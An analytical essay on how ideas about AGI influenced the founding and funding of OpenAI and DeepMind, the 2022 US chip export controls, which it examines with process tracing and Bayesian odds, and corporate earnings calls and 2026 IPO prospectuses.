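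Altman's joke about Yudkowsky could still be accurate. His thanks to Muehlhauser in 2015 confirm that he was in touch with Yudkowsky's institute just before he proposed the lab. But his proposal to Musk does not mention Yudkowsky, and the writer he had singled out for praise that year was Bostrom. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) gives a rival explanation for Altman's interest in AI. It traces his turn toward ambitious technology at Y Combinator, including AI, to the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that progress had stagnated. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky "interested many of us" is therefore credible, but the claim that he was "critical in the decision" needs support from a witness or a document from 2015.

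### DeepMind's founders and first funders

Altman's claim about DeepMind is the easiest to check. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel, who invested.

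1843's *DeepMind and Google* gives Hassabis a more active role. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture he gave was an "alibi" for a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. The two accounts are compatible but draw on different sources. Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to CFR, the think tank where he works. Hassabis refused to speak to *1843*, whose writer relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Since Hassabis was already looking for Thiel, he might well have reached him without Yudkowsky, but the meeting seems less likely without the conference.

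Thiel does not seem to have invested in DeepMind out of fear of AI. He had told the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long to arrive. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Contrarian investors like to tell this kind of story about themselves, but if it is true, Thiel took the prospect of AGI from the people around Yudkowsky without sharing most of their worry about it.

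Other early backers did worry about AI, though their money still funded AGI research. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI because it might have a dangerous outcome. He said this before OpenAI existed and long before the lawsuit, so he had less reason to shape his account. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested and has given a similar reason.

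Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AGI in about 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil predicted that growing computing power would bring rapid progress, and he was broadly optimistic about the result. Hagey instead credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders. Legg's writing from around 2001 could help decide between the two accounts, since in the interview he was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier.

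The early investors also did not fund DeepMind for long. The LessWrong review describes growing money problems that led to the sale to Google in 2014. Google then paid for DeepMind's research. If Musk's account is right, Google co-founder Larry Page expected AI to bring utopia and thought that fear of it was a prejudice.

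## Testing one decision: the United States chip export controls of 2022

OpenAI's founders left emails from the weeks when they made their decision, but outsiders rarely get such records for a government decision. Without them, researchers turn to process tracing, setting out rival explanations of a single decision and testing them against the surviving evidence from each step. In *Process Tracing*, Bennett and Checkel date the term to psychology around 1970 and credit the political scientist Alexander George with bringing it to historical cases in 1979.

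The October 2022 controls on chip exports to China suit this method because several of the people who designed them came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and some have since described their reasoning.

### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by how likely it is to appear if an explanation is true and how likely it is to appear if the explanation is false. Combining these two likelihoods gives four kinds of test, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) arranges in a table for teaching.

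Suppose detectives suspect a man of a shooting. An old quarrel with the victim is a straw in the wind, because it is only slightly more common among the guilty than the innocent. His presence in the city that night is a hoop test. If he was abroad, he didn't do it, but being in the city is weak evidence of guilt because most innocent residents were there too. A smoking gun in his hand is close to conclusive, but its absence does little to clear him because few murderers are caught holding one. A clear video of the shooting would be doubly decisive, because it would either identify him or rule him out.

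The table shows how much each test changes the probability estimate of someone who starts at 50%. The probabilities in the second and third columns are examples by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, which Bennett reprints in an appendix.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
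| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Collier wrote that failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but here the explanation keeps an 11% probability after failing. He also warned readers not to apply the categories rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four names because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. The names are still useful for planning research because they remind the researcher to ask, before looking for a document, what its absence would mean.

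Bennett applies the tests to Nina Tannenwald's study of why American leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. He starts with a 40% probability that a moral taboo restrained them. Tannenwald found that officials had raised moral objections in meetings, which lifts the probability only to 46%, because they might have raised them even if they really feared retaliation. She also found that advocates of nuclear use complained about the taboo. People seldom complain about a constraint that doesn't exist, so this evidence, taken alone, lifts the probability from 40% to 73%. The equivalent evidence for the chip controls would be a complaint in 2022, from an official who opposed them, that colleagues were obsessed with AGI.

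Jacobs explains in his chapter of the book that ideas are harder to trace than most causes. A researcher has to show that the decision-makers held the idea, that they applied it to this decision, and that it did not merely reflect the circumstances they faced. Because politicians tend to give high-minded reasons in public, Jacobs puts more weight on what they say to each other in private.

### What the government did

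On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced that companies would need licenses to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions on machines took effect that day, and those on chips followed later in the month. Officials told sellers to expect refusals. The rules covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by Gregory Allen, the data-exchange condition aimed the controls at chips that work together in data centers to train and run large AI models, and spared those in game consoles.

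BIS also restricted American software for designing such chips, and components that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines. It reached foreign suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

The AGI explanation is that officials acted because they believed AGI or self-improving AI was near. The military explanation is that they wanted to slow China's armed forces and its surveillance of its own citizens, and that concerns about ordinary AI and supercomputers were enough to justify the controls. The extension explanation is that they were continuing a campaign that had begun with the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, using tools the first Trump administration had tried.

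Officials could have had all three reasons. Fairfield and Charman advise restating such explanations so that only one can be true, for example by asking which motive mattered most. Here, the true explanation is the reason without which the government would not have imposed such broad controls.

Researchers should write down their predictions before looking at the evidence, because afterwards they can make almost any fact fit a favorite explanation.

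| What to examine | AGI | Military | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasons | Forecasts of AGI or self-improving AI | Reports on Chinese weapons and surveillance | Lessons from Huawei and SMIC |
| First target | Chips that train the largest models | Whatever Chinese forces use | Equipment and companies that earlier rules had reached |
| Timing | Follows advances in AI | Follows Chinese military activity | Follows the rules of 2019 and 2020 |
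| Later changes | Tighter as AI advances, looser under officials who doubt AGI is near | Tight for as long as the threat lasts | Steady closing of loopholes |

### The official purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls by citing China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. It describes China's use of advanced computing in military planning, logistics, electronic warfare and surveillance, and in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Its statement of purpose notes China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 but does not mention AGI.

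How much the silence matters depends on the kind of document. Jacobs found that the German officials who designed the first public pension scheme in 1889 never discussed whether later governments might raid the fund. He could treat this as evidence that they had overlooked the risk, because the transcripts were fairly complete and some participants would have gained by raising it. The same inference is weaker for an export regulation. Weapons and human rights are familiar grounds for such controls, while a forecast of AGI would have been an unusual one in 2022, so any officials who believed in it had good reason to leave it out.

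The official purpose still counts slightly against the AGI explanation. Bennett gives the example of a murder with two equally likely suspects, a trained killer who owns ten weapons and a jealous lover with only a gun and a knife. A shooting is consistent with the trained killer's guilt, but it lowers the probability of that guilt from one in two to one in six, because the lover was five times as likely to use a gun. A statement about weapons and surveillance is likewise consistent with a hidden belief in AGI, but somewhat more likely without one.

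The military explanation also accounts for the breadth of the controls. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers. According to Allen, the centers kept getting them through shell companies. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. An official who worried only about China's military could conclude that the United States had to cut off every Chinese buyer.

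### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan told a Special Competitive Studies Project summit that staying "a couple of generations ahead" in chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal is consistent with the belief that the leader in AI will gain lasting dominance.

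But the speech has a more ordinary explanation, which doesn't depend on any belief about AGI. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Sullivan's National Security Council staff, pointed out in 2025 that Western governments had never tried to keep the Soviet Union only two generations behind. He said the more relaxed approach came after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival. If so, Sullivan was returning to Cold War practice in response to a dangerous adversary.

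The rest of the speech covered much more than AI. Sullivan (2022), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, also promoted American production of medicines and fuels, and investment in clean energy. CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a trade column from the following week, listed four policy pillars, starting with investment in science and the training of scientists and engineers. A keyword search would match Sullivan's mention of the Manhattan Project, which later became the standard model for a national AGI program, but he mentioned it only to say that a new law spent more on chips and research than the bomb had cost.

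### The CSET papers and the order of events

The most detailed account of how the controls came about is a September 2025 article in The Wire China, a news magazine whose reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that Ben Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-authored papers at CSET calling for tighter control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission recommended export controls that year.

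Jacobs calls such people "mobile carriers" of ideas and suggests checking whether policy changed after they arrived, which it did in this case. But Jacobs adds that superiors sometimes hire experts to justify a policy they already want, and Biden's team ordered work on controls as early as the transition.

The policy the carriers brought with them, export controls on chips, is compatible with all three explanations. Buchanan's 2020 paper "The AI Triad" argued that modern AI depends on computing power as well as on data and algorithms. That is a reason to restrict chips in order to restrict AI, whether or not AGI is close.

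McGuire's account of the policy's origins favors extension. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," he told The Wire, and the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. The administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, but suppliers kept shipping goods from outside the United States, so in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop Huawei from buying chips made in Taiwan. It then blacklisted SMIC and pressed the Dutch government to limit sales of chipmaking machines. The CSET work dates from about the same time, so it was partly a response to these measures.

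The order of the work is more telling, because the Biden officials started with chipmaking equipment, where their predecessors had left off, and only later extended the plan to AI chips. If they had started from a forecast of AGI, they would probably have put AI chips first. They also restricted equipment for making flash memory, which stores data and has no special role in training AI.

The dates also rule out some causes. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the government shouldn't do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released and before Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that August, so neither event can explain the decision. Nor can the Chinese military exercises that followed Pelosi's visit, although one former official said they made it clearer that the government needed to act quickly.

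### What the officials said later

The best direct evidence for the AGI explanation is ChinaTalk's interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025. Several former officials told The Wire that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls. In the interview, he said that in 2022 "a big focus was LM [language model] development" and where officials thought it was going. He said nuclear modeling and weapons design were real uses and the easiest to explain, but too small in scale for export controls to affect them much.

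This comes close to an admission that the reason officials stressed in public was not the main one, and people rarely volunteer such admissions. But it does not prove that expectations of AGI motivated the controls. An official could expect language models to become very useful to soldiers, spies and hackers without expecting them to match people at most cognitive tasks or to improve themselves. When the host, Jordan Schneider, asked earlier in the interview how much the chance of science-fiction outcomes had influenced policy at the time, Chhabra answered by describing what AI could do in 2025.

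He also had a motive for saying that officials saw language models coming in 2022. The story makes those officials look farsighted and supports the position of Anthropic, where he was by then head of national security policy. Anthropic campaigns for strict chip controls and expects transformative AI within a few years. He had discussed technology competition with China in public on 30 September 2022, one week before the controls, at the event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). That transcript is the place to start checking his memory, because he spoke before ChatGPT was released and before he represented an AI company.

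Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, offered a fourth explanation. He told The Wire that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. Ball did not work on the 2022 decision, so this is an outsider's interpretation. But Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition with China, according to four people who knew of his instructions. He wanted the chip controls themselves to be narrow, however.

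### What happened after 2022

An explanation of one decision usually implies something about later ones, and the chip controls have changed many times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS bans chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion" rule sets limits on AI chip sales worldwide | Tighter |
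| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the diffusion rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | It lets Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China for a 15% cut | Looser |
| August 2025 | It requires licenses for equipment going to foreign chipmakers' Chinese plants | Tighter |
| November 2026 | It requires licenses for AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

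All three explanations predict the changes made to the controls in 2023 and 2024. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes these changes mostly as fixes. Nvidia had slowed the connections on its chips to get under the limit, so BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion and began measuring computing power per unit of chip area. These fixes don't show what motivated the controls, because a government that wanted its controls to work would have made them whatever it feared.

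The argument over where to set the new limit is more informative. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to one of the redesigned models, but the White House and the three other departments involved refused. The former CSET staff worked mainly in the White House. If officials in the other departments were as strict by their own judgment, rather than simply following the White House, then officials did not need to have absorbed CSET's ideas to favor a strict limit.

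The loosening of 2025 seems to fit the AGI explanation better than the military one, but other changes could also explain it. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near, and the administration allowed sales of chips that its predecessor would probably have blocked, even though China's armed forces had not become less threatening. However, the administration was also using export controls as leverage in trade talks, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had direct access to the president, and the White House had closed the office that designed the original controls. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, objected to the diffusion rule because it restricted sales to friendly countries, but he still wanted to keep advanced chips from reaching China illegally.

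The November 2026 rule is evidence against the view that doubts about AGI caused the loosening. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them, and the rule closed this route. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If doubts about AGI had caused the loosening, the same administration should not have closed the route, unless its officials had changed their minds as AI improved. They may well have, but allowing for that makes the AGI explanation hard to refute. Jacobs warns that theories in which people learn from events are difficult to test unless the researcher specifies in advance what would change those people's minds. Dated statements by the officials who approved the 2026 rule would help show whether they had changed theirs.

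These later decisions are weak evidence about 2022 because different people made them. They are better evidence on whether a government needs to believe in AGI to restrict chips, and the first Trump administration's campaign against Huawei had already shown that it does not.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule in odds form says how to put several pieces of evidence together:

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

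The researcher compares the AGI explanation with each of its two rivals, so every piece of evidence needs two likelihood ratios. The numbers below are illustrative, rough judgments, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | AGI against military | AGI against extension |
|---|---|---|
| The official purpose is weapons and surveillance | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sullivan wants "as large of a lead as possible" | 5/4 | 5/4 |
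| Work starts with equipment and reuses the Huawei tools | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chhabra recalls a focus on language models | 2 | 3 |
| Officials later tighten and loosen the controls | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 5/6 | 5/8 |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, the final odds are 5 to 6 for AGI against military and 5 to 8 for AGI against extension. That works out to 26% for AGI, 32% for military and 42% for extension. No explanation is far ahead, which seems about right for evidence this indirect. A skeptic who started the AGI explanation at 10% and split the rest equally would put it at 7% after the evidence.

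The result depends most on Chhabra's remark. A reader who thinks that an interest in language models is hardly evidence of a belief in AGI might lower the remark's ratios to 1 and 1.5. The probability of the AGI explanation would then fall from 26% to 15%.

The result also depends on which decision is being tested. The order of the work is strong evidence against the AGI explanation for the whole package, which includes chipmaking equipment, but it is close to neutral for the later decision to add AI chips. Setting its ratios to 1 for that decision raises the probability of the AGI explanation to 50%. Ideas about where AI was heading may well have influenced the AI chip controls more than the rest of the package.

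### When two accounts come from one source

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose a researcher finds an article in which an unnamed former official also recalls that language models were a major concern in 2022. If the researcher treats this as independent of Chhabra's interview and multiplies by 2 and 3 again, the odds favor the AGI explanation by 5 to 3 over the military explanation and by 15 to 8 over extension. Its probability rises from 26% to 47%, well above that of either rival.

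If the unnamed official was Chhabra, the second account adds no new evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct probability is still 26%. The hypothesis that appears to win would do so only because of counting his testimony twice.

Most real cases are less clear-cut. The official might be a colleague who attended the same meetings but has since discussed them with Chhabra. Fairfield and Charman would then ask how likely the second account is under each explanation, given the first. Suppose that probability is 90% if the AGI explanation is true, 80% if the military one is, and 75% if the extension one is. The second account then favors the AGI explanation over the other two by ratios of only 1.125 and 1.2, and the probability of the AGI explanation rises to 29%.

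The published accounts of the controls make this mistake easy. The Wire quotes an unnamed observer who called them a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations", a phrase from Allen's analysis for CSIS. The same article also quotes Allen by name, so a careless reader could count him as three people. Many of the article's other sources are anonymous, and it appeared in the same month as Chhabra's interview. Sullivan's speech and the text of the controls are not fully independent either, because the same White House team was behind both.

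Even many more interviews with that team would therefore add less evidence than one might expect. A White House memo from 2021 would be much more useful, especially one that gave the reasons for adding AI chips to the plan. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030, though the government can withhold classified ones for longer.

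## AGI and superintelligence in earnings calls and company filings

Most companies on American stock exchanges explain their spending to investors every three months, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and on earnings calls, where executives read prepared remarks and answer analysts' questions. A researcher can count how often companies mention AGI and check whether they give it as a reason to spend. President Biden's records, by contrast, stay closed until at least 2030.

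### How to count talk of AGI

As with citation tracing, the researcher first decides what to search, such as every earnings call since 2020 by a company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

The search terms should include AGI, ASI, "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement", which means AI systems building better AI systems. "Superintelligence" is one word in the company's own transcript of Meta's October 2025 call (Meta, 2025) but two in AllMind's machine-made transcript of the same call, *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2025), so a search for the single word would miss it there. The software also inserted another speaker's legal disclaimer into the middle of Mark Zuckerberg's argument about superintelligence.

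Keyword searches for these terms also return false matches. "AGI" can mean adjusted gross income in American tax law, and it is the stock symbol of Alamos Gold, a Canadian mining company. Meta's AI division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so an executive can say "superintelligence" while discussing only hiring.

The researcher then separates prepared remarks from questions, because an analyst who raises AGI reveals nothing about the company. Two people should independently code whether each executive says AGI is coming, denies it or only mentions it, and whether the executive uses it to justify spending. The table uses invented numbers to show how much a count can shrink over these steps.

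| Step | Calls | Share of 500 calls |
|---|---|---|
| A search term appears | 40 | 8% |
| The term refers to advanced AI | 25 | 5% |
| An executive uses it | 15 | 3% |
| An executive gives it as a reason for spending | 3 | 0.6% |

Dividing by the number of calls allows comparison between quarters, but it gives a small retailer the same weight as a giant data-center builder. If the three calls in the last row came from the three biggest spenders, the idea could matter a great deal to total investment. A good study would therefore also report those companies' share of total spending.

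### What the existing counts cover

There are many counts of how often companies mention "AI" on earnings calls. The data company FactSet searched the 498 S&P 500 calls held from 15 March to 11 June 2026 and found the term on 337 of them, or 68%, compared with a ten-year average of 103 calls (Butters, 2026, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*). Using the same method, FactSet found "inflation" on 220 calls.

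The record number of earnings calls mentioning AI has risen quickly. Butters (2025) counted 306 for the third quarter of 2025. FactSet (2026) counted 331 for the fourth quarter and later raised the figure to 334, probably because some companies had not yet held their calls at the time of the first count. More recently, Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026) put AI mentions outside the technology sector in August at about 2.7 times the previous year's level. One executive who mentions AI repeatedly can raise that figure, whereas FactSet counts each call once.

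FactSet's share-price data give mixed evidence on whether investors reward executives for bringing up AI. From the end of 2025, shares of companies that cited AI on their first-quarter calls rose 13.1% on average, compared with 7.7% for the others. But the median gain was lower for companies that cited AI, at 5.5% against 6.2%, so a few large winners must have pulled up their average.

*AI and Productivity* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, examines what executives say about AI and productivity. It draws on about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed American companies between 2000 and 2025. The researchers extracted sentences containing words such as "productive" and "efficiency", then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, such as those about a "productive meeting". The model also coded whether each remaining sentence involved AI,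 whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future.

By the end of 2025, about 15% of the sentences about productivity mentioned AI. About 95% of those were about future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the sentences that did not mention AI. Executives are willing to talk about benefits they haven't yet seen, which is a reason to be cautious about their AGI forecasts too.

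The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) links how companies talk about AI on earnings calls to investment. It scores each call by taking the sentences that contain terms such as "AI", "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", subtracting the number of negative words in them from the number of positive words, and dividing by the total number of sentences in the call. It counts a company as AI-positive in any quarter when its score is more than one standard deviation above the long-run average. The share of such companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% by the third quarter of 2025.

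In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by the rest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for most of the AI-positive group's contribution. This is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction, since a company that has just committed billions to data centers has good reason to speak positively about AI.

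None of these studies counts mentions of AGI. The San Francisco list doesn't include "AGI" or "superintelligence". Zuckerberg's October 2025 argument for building early in case superintelligence arrives contains none of the listed terms, so a search for those terms, meant to measure optimism about AI, would miss one of the clearest statements linking superintelligence to spending.

Nobody appears to have published a count of mentions of AGI or superintelligence across earnings calls. The closest substitutes come from AlphaSense, a search service for business documents. Axios' *OpenAI is the hot buzzword on corporate earnings calls* (2025) reports that AlphaSense had found 31 mentions of OpenAI on major companies' calls partway through the autumn quarter. Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls* reports that mentions of "agentic AI", "digital labor" and similar terms rose 779%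 in a year, but gives no starting number, so the number of mentions is unclear.

### Building early in case superintelligence arrives

Without a count, the evidence is individual statements, and Meta's are among the most explicit. According to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors in July that superintelligence would come "sooner rather than later", though probably in years rather than quarters. He defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which is close to Bostrom's definition.

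In October he gave uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive as a reason to spend. Some people expected it in a few years, he said, and others in five, seven or more. Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, the company would use the extra computing power in its core business.

Zuckerberg was not asserting that superintelligence was near, and his argument doesn't need it to be. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival, *G* the gain from being ready for it, and *L* the loss from having built too much if it comes late. Building early pays on average when

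*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

or when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 100. If unused computers would cost Meta 50, it should build early only if *p* is above 33%. If it can put them to work on advertising and lose only 5, a probability of 5% is enough. A company can therefore act on short AGI timelines while thinking them unlikely.

The fallback also weakens the case that the timelines caused the spending. If Meta could use nearly all the capacity anyway, it might have built nearly as much without considering superintelligence. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that finance chief Susan Li expected the dollar growth in capital spending to be "notably larger in 2026 than 2025" and pointed to expanding computing needs. Internal budgets showing how much of the increase Meta assigned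 to the possibility of superintelligence arriving early would be much better evidence than either executive's remarks.

Zuckerberg also promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta was describing a product with billions of users, so even if the word came from the safety community, Meta did not adopt Bostrom's argument about decisive strategic advantage along with it.

Japan's SoftBank and China's Alibaba have been bolder. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2024 that ASI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive in about ten years. A year later he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for ASI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal in AI, and that Alibaba would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years than it had in the past decade.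 In September he told a company conference that AGI was only a step toward ASI. But on the November 2025 earnings call he defended the spending by saying that Alibaba could not install servers fast enough to meet customers' orders.

### Customer demand as the reason

US companies usually justify their capital spending as Wu did in November, by citing customer demand. Alphabet attributed its $24 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 to "the demand we're experiencing from cloud customers" and to growth opportunities across the company, as quoted in a San Francisco Fed publication. Amazon spent $34.2 billion that quarter and also cited demand for AI and its core services. Companies can evidently justify spending on this scale without mentioning superintelligence.

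Meta did not have a large cloud business in 2025, so it could not point to customers waiting to rent its computers and had to give investors another explanation. This may account for some of the difference in language, even if executives at all three companies had the same expectations.

Customer demand is also partly tied to belief in AGI, because AI developers are among the customers. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's prospectus, the company has computing agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. If Anthropic signed them because it expected AI to start improving itself, then a forecast from AI safety circles reached its suppliers as ordinary computing orders. Amazon's executives could then truthfully say they were responding to demand, and a keyword search of Amazon's calls would not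 find the forecast.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly all these companies, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has shown little interest in AGI as a milestone. At a panel in November 2025, he said the timing of human-level AI was somewhat academic because existing systems were already useful enough to transform many industries. He may well believe this, but Nvidia also has little to gain from tying its sales to a date that could slip.

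### How the law shapes a filing

A company selling shares to the public for the first time in the United States must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company if the document contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

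Executives have more freedom on earnings calls. A 1995 law generally protects forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and warns of what could make them wrong, which is why Meta's calls open with a disclaimer. The law does not protect forecasts made in initial public offerings.

Lawyers have strong reasons to remove boasts from a prospectus and add warnings. Wang (2026) explained for Reuters that risk factors inform investors but also shield companies from later liability. An ambitious plan that survives legal review is therefore better evidence of a company's intentions than the same plan in a speech, while a warning is weaker evidence of its fears because listing one more risk has almost no downside.

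SpaceX owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Wang reported in April that Musk had been promoting AI data centers in space, but that SpaceX had told investors in its filing that the data centers relied on unproven technologies and might never become commercially viable. Anyone counting only Musk's speeches would overestimate what the company was willing to claim formally.

Legal rules can also explain why a company document contains nothing about the power of AI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The rule covering such notices limits them to bare facts about the offering, so this omission from the notice is not evidence of what Anthropic believed.

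### The prospectuses of 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic have published their prospectuses. OpenAI had also filed by June (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but its draft apparently remains confidential. OpenAI has put off its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*).

SpaceX's pitch was commercial. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that the company estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of it to AI, mostly business applications. Companies routinely define their potential markets generously, and these estimates are not sales forecasts, so the figure is weak evidence that SpaceX expected something like AGI. Some of the AI risks were also commercial. According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some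 markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools.

Filings can also omit information investors would want. Four days after SpaceX listed on 12 June, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the company's IPO filing did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026).

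Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, uses language much closer to the safety community's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, but most of Anthropic's text has little to do with extinction. Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including autonomous behavior and recursive self-improvement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

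Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety closely, argued that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Their judgments differ because the warning is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

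The warning is also less informative because Amodei had already given his estimate publicly, so Anthropic could hardly leave the risk out of a document that investors can sue over.

Anthropic's business plan is better evidence, because false statements in such a document can carry heavy penalties. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. The plan thus turns Good's intelligence explosion into a reason to race. Anthropic has also committed money to it. Estimates of its computing commitments range from Huxiu's figure of more than $530 billion, for services and leases over eight to ten years, to Mowshowitz's rough total of $800 billion.

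Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and gives the date of the last stage as "20XX?". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. According to Mills, Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its models' abilities might advance faster than it can develop safety measures.

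The prospectus is therefore strong evidence that a company can accept the safety community's warning and still race. It does little to show that the idea spread to outsiders, because Anthropic's leaders came from that community or worked closely with it. The race in the plan is also between companies, although Anthropic's list of risks includes a warning that AI could concentrate power "both within and between countries" and destabilize world politics.

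Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but the sale does not show what the buyers believed. Some may have been betting on self-improving AI, while others had a simpler reason to buy. Huxiu reports that the company's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier.

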